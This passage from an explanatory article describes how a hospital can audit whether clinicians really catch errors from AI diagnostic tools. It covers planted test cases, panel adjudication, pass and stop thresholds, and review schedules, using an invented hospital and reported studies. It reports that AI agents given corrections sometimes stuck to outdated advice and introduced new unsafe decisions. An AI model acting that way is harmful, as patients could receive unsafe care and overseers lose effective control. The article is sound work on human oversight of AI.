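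A hospital would need the same attention to detail, because a radiologist may become suspicious if a patient has no earlier scans, an odd record number or a referral note in an unfamiliar style. After the test, the hospital can ask the radiologists which scans they suspected and recalculate the catch rate without those. It should tell staff in advance that some scans during the year will be tests, without saying which. If the announcement alone makes them more careful, the hospital can keep planting a few errors to maintain the benefit.

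A declared test is still useful for comparison. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for calibrating AI judgement in science, introduces one known error into a verified reference and compares a neutral condition with an explicit request for an audit. It would need validation with clinical cases and clinical adjudicators before use in patient care. In the invented hospital, team B catches six of 30 errors in routine work. When the hospital announces a test and asks the same radiologists to look for mistakes, they catch 24 of 30 similar errors. They evidently have the knowledge to find these errors but do not use it on a normal shift.

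Planted errors also make the tool look worse than it is. Each site handles about 333 scans a month, of which about 17, or 5 per cent, have wrong outputs. Adding 30 planted errors a month for four months would raise that share to 13 per cent in each month, while adding all 120 in one month would raise it to 30 per cent for that month.

Frequent AI errors may not make reviewers more alert, and so may not inflate the catch rate. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They told the participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. Its accuracy was 90 per cent on the first ten sounds, then fell to 60 per cent, 50 per cent and finally zero. Only six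 participants mentioned afterwards that it had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Participants lost confidence in their own diagnoses sooner than they lost trust in the AI.

A laboratory session with heart sounds and no patient is very different from work in a radiology department, and the decline was unusually steep. Even so, the result means a hospital can't assume it knows whether frequent errors raise or lower the catch rate in its test. It can check by comparing catch rates from weeks with many planted errors and weeks with few.

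### Keeping planted errors away from patients

The hospital should never alter the tool's output for a patient who is waiting for a diagnosis. It can instead use old scans from elsewhere that have a settled diagnosis and permission for this use. The hospital gives each scan an invented name and record number, attaches a wrong output, and places the scan in the live worklist.

Invented cases can end up in real records. Houston limited its fake fingerprint cases to property and non-violent crimes because its rules kept searches for those crimes within a local database. Its analysts also compare DNA profiles with an internal list of staff and purchased samples, which keeps test profiles out of the national database. A hospital could similarly keep a list of test identities for which the reporting software would not release reports, send bills or alert other departments.

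A coordinator has to watch each planted case, because software can't stop a radiologist from telephoning the neurosurgeon about it. The coordinator has to tell the radiologist that the case was a test as soon as she signs the report or tries to escalate. She will probably be more alert for the rest of that shift, so the coordinator should plant no more than one error per person per shift.

Planted scans also take radiologists' time away from real patients. At four minutes each, 120 planted scans take eight hours. A false bleed also moves to the top of the worklist, ahead of people who may actually be bleeding, so the coordinator should release such a scan only when no emergency scan is waiting, and withdraw it if one arrives.

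This precaution means that the test mostly samples quiet periods, when reviewers have time to look. The hospital needs a simulated shift with interruptions and a full list to find out what happens on a busy night, although everyone will know it is a rehearsal. Some tasks are hard to reproduce in a planted case. Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that in live ultrasound the operator selects the images that the AI receives. A recorded case leaves out that step, so the hospital would have to check real examinations to find errors caused by poor image selection.

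### Who decides that an output was wrong

The hospital knows the right answer when it has planted the error, but it needs a panel to judge the tool's own errors, and panels disagree more than one might expect.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClinTraj, an audit that replayed 300 cases to AI systems in stages. At each stage, a system had to choose tests, treatment and whether to discharge the patient, using only the information available by then. A language model judge marked the first error in each case. In a pilot, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 of these first errors. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) was only 0.28 on whether the decision contained an error at all, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable.

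The pilot probably makes clinicians look less consistent than they are. The judge had already marked all 50 decisions as errors, so the annotators had few plainly good decisions to agree on. Clinicians are also more likely to disagree about whether a patient should go home today than about whether a scan shows blood. Still, hospitals now use AI for such debatable decisions, and two panels could give the same reviewer very different catch rates.

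Even a low panel error rate matters when AI errors are rare. Suppose a panel recognises all 50 wrong outputs among 1,000 but also mistakes 5 per cent of the 950 correct ones for errors. It will report about 97 errors. A perfect reviewer, who overrides the 50 real errors and nothing else, would appear to have a catch rate of 51 per cent.

For its main results, ClinTraj used a stricter procedure that a hospital could copy:

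- Three people rate each decision independently, and the middle rating counts.
- A senior physician decides if the ratings for harm differ by two or more levels on a four-level scale, if one person calls a decision acceptable and another calls it unacceptable, or if someone disputes a critical treatment, discharge or emergency action.
- A senior physician also checks a random tenth of the remaining decisions.

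About 23 per cent of decisions met the criteria for referral. When senior physicians checked a random sample of the rest, they moved only 2 per cent across the line between safe and unsafe or between acceptable and unacceptable. That figure may be too low, because they could see the three earlier ratings and may have deferred to them. A hospital could hide those ratings until the senior physician has given her own.

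Hindsight can also distort the panel's judgment. The ClinTraj annotators knew the final diagnosis, but at each stage they saw only the information available at that point, and they could not revise a rating after submitting it. For a head scan, the panel should decide separately whether the output was wrong and whether the radiologist should have noticed. A later scan or operation can help answer the first question, but the second depends on what was on her screen at the time. The hospital should not count an error against her if no competent reader could have seen it.

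A language model can't yet replace the panel. The language-model judge in ClinTraj rated 50 per cent of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5 per cent in the physicians' reference standard. The physicians checked a sample of 150 first errors that the judge had marked and confirmed only 84.

### What happens after an objection

In the catch rate, an error usually counts as corrected once the reviewer rejects the output. But if the AI system keeps working on the same patient, the rejection may change nothing. Chen and colleagues tested this on those 150 first errors. They stopped each case at the error and let the same system continue from there several times, with different feedback. A bare rejection stated only that the decision had not been accepted and that the system should reconsider. A reasoned correction gave the problem, the right action and the clinical reason.

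| Feedback to the AI | Original error resolved at the next stage | New potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Reasoned correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection worked no better than saying nothing. A reasoned correction resolved three times as many errors, with little difference between structured corrections and ordinary prose. But new problems also followed a reasoned correction more often than a bare rejection, by 10.5 percentage points (confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). After a reasoned correction, only 39.6 per cent of cases ended with the error resolved, a defensible decision and no new potentially unsafe problem.

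One possible reason is that the systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21 per cent of the new problems after a reasoned correction and 13 per cent after a bare rejection. The quality of the corrections may also have contributed, since a model wrote them and the annotators considered 72 per cent clinically valid. An experienced physician might write better ones. Nobody treated a patient on the basis of these decisions, so the percentages describe potential harm.

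The experiment gives a hospital with a discharge-planning agent a reason to test more than the reject button. A tester can plant an error in a copy of the system, ask the physician to object in her usual way, and follow the agent's next two decisions. The agent will probably repeat the mistake if the button doesn't send it the physician's reasons. If the button does send them, she needs time to read the revised plan as carefully as the original.

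The head-scan tool doesn't change its output when a radiologist disagrees, but an override can still fail to correct the final report. In the invented hospital, the auditors check all 128 overrides against the final reports. In four of team A's 45 catches, the radiologist deleted the false outline but left the word "haemorrhage" in the drafted text. Team A therefore corrected 41 errors, and 28 remain instead of 24.

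### Pass, repair or stop

The hospital should set its criteria for success before anyone sees a result. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that success could mean either that the clinician and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or that they do no worse than the clinician without AI. In their experiment, participants never met both criteria at once. When the AI was 90 per cent accurate, participants with its help were right about 81 per cent of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. When its accuracy fell to 60 per cent or below, they did better than the AI but worse than participants did before seeing its advice.

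Each definition has a weakness if the hospital uses it alone. Any competent doctor can outperform a broken AI, and a doctor who only matches her unaided performance when using an excellent AI may be making its results worse. A hospital that expects both better diagnoses and protection against failures should require doctors to meet both definitions.

The invented hospital has the figures it needs because it ran the tool silently before go-live. Reading without AI, its radiologists made 40 errors per 1,000 scans and missed 12 bleeds. They were right on 75 per cent of the scans that the tool got wrong. The hospital decides it can tolerate a drop of ten percentage points on such scans, so the pass mark for planted errors is 65 per cent. Any result between "pass" and "stop" means "repair", which allows the team to keep using the tool while the hospital fixes the problem by a set date.

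| Measure | Pass | Stop | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors (95% interval, adjusted for clustering) | All above 65% | All below 50% | 69% to 88% | 9% to 39% |
| Errors left per 1,000 outputs | Below 40 | Above 50 | 28 | 94 |
| Missed bleeds per 1,000 outputs | Up to 12 | Above 20 | 9 | 31 |
| Overrides that took full effect | At least 98% | Below 90% | 60 of 64 (94%) | 64 of 64 |

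Team B fails at the three-month review, after only 30 planted errors. Its site switches the tool off and goes back to unaided reading. Team B leaves 94 errors when using the AI, while the AI alone would leave 50 and the radiologists without AI left only 40. Team A's first 30 planted errors give an unclear result, so the team continues while the hospital plants another 90. At six months, team A passes on everything except the leftover text in its reports, which the hospital has to fix.

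The right repair depends on the cause, and the tests together can often identify it.

| Finding | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers sign faster than they could read | Too many outputs for the available hours | More staff, or fewer outputs to check |
| They catch errors in an announced test but not in routine work | Time pressure, interruptions or habit | Protected reading time, and prompt feedback on missed planted errors |
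| They miss errors even in an announced test | They don't know the tool's weaknesses or have lost skill | Training on those failures, and practice with the AI off |
| They find the error once they see an earlier scan or the history | The display hides what they need | Show that information next to the output |
| They reject many correct outputs | Distrust after false alarms | Fewer false alarms, and feedback on wrongful overrides |
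| Their objections don't reach the final decision | Faulty software or too little authority | Repair the software, or give reviewers the final say |
| The AI makes more errors than at go-live | Changes in patients, equipment or software | Restrict or suspend the tool and involve the developer |

Team B belongs in the second row because it did well in the announced test, so another training course would probably achieve little. The hospital could make its radiologists record a first judgement on every scan before seeing the AI's advice, but Schlicker and colleagues found no overall benefit from this method. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who answered first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's advice first. That block also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, which may have confused participants.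 A hospital that wants to try the method should test whether it raises its own catch rate before making it permanent.

While the tool is off, Team B can't prove that its radiologists have improved. The hospital could restart the tool for a few of them, have a colleague read every scan independently, and plant a new set of errors. If this small group passes, the others can start using the tool again.

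### When to repeat the review

Gaube and colleagues combine scheduled checks of aggregated data, for example weekly or monthly, with extra ones after incidents, sudden shifts in performance or system updates. A hospital could treat the full review in the same way. The invented hospital plans one every year and an earlier one after any of these events:

- the developer changes the model, its threshold or the way it displays findings
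- the hospital buys a new scanner, changes its scanning protocol or starts to treat a different group of patients
- a third of the reviewers have joined since the last test, or an outside reading service takes over some shifts
- the number of outputs per reviewer rises by a fifth
- a patient suffers serious harm, or nearly does, after a reviewer accepted a wrong output
- the hospital has repaired a failure that an earlier review found

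The override rate is useful here as an alarm. At 6.4 per cent of 333 scans, each team should override about 21 outputs a month, and the number would rarely fall below 8 or rise above 34 by chance. If a month falls outside that range, someone should find out what has changed. The yearly review should go ahead even if the rate is steady, because team B's rate would not have triggered the alarm.

The hospital can test the tool directly every month on a fixed set of scans, much as Clauser recommends for mammography. It shouldn't wait for reviewers to report that the tool has become worse, because so few people noticed this in the heart-sound experiment. The hospital needs to replace the planted errors for each review, since radiologists will remember a striking scan and tell their colleagues about it.
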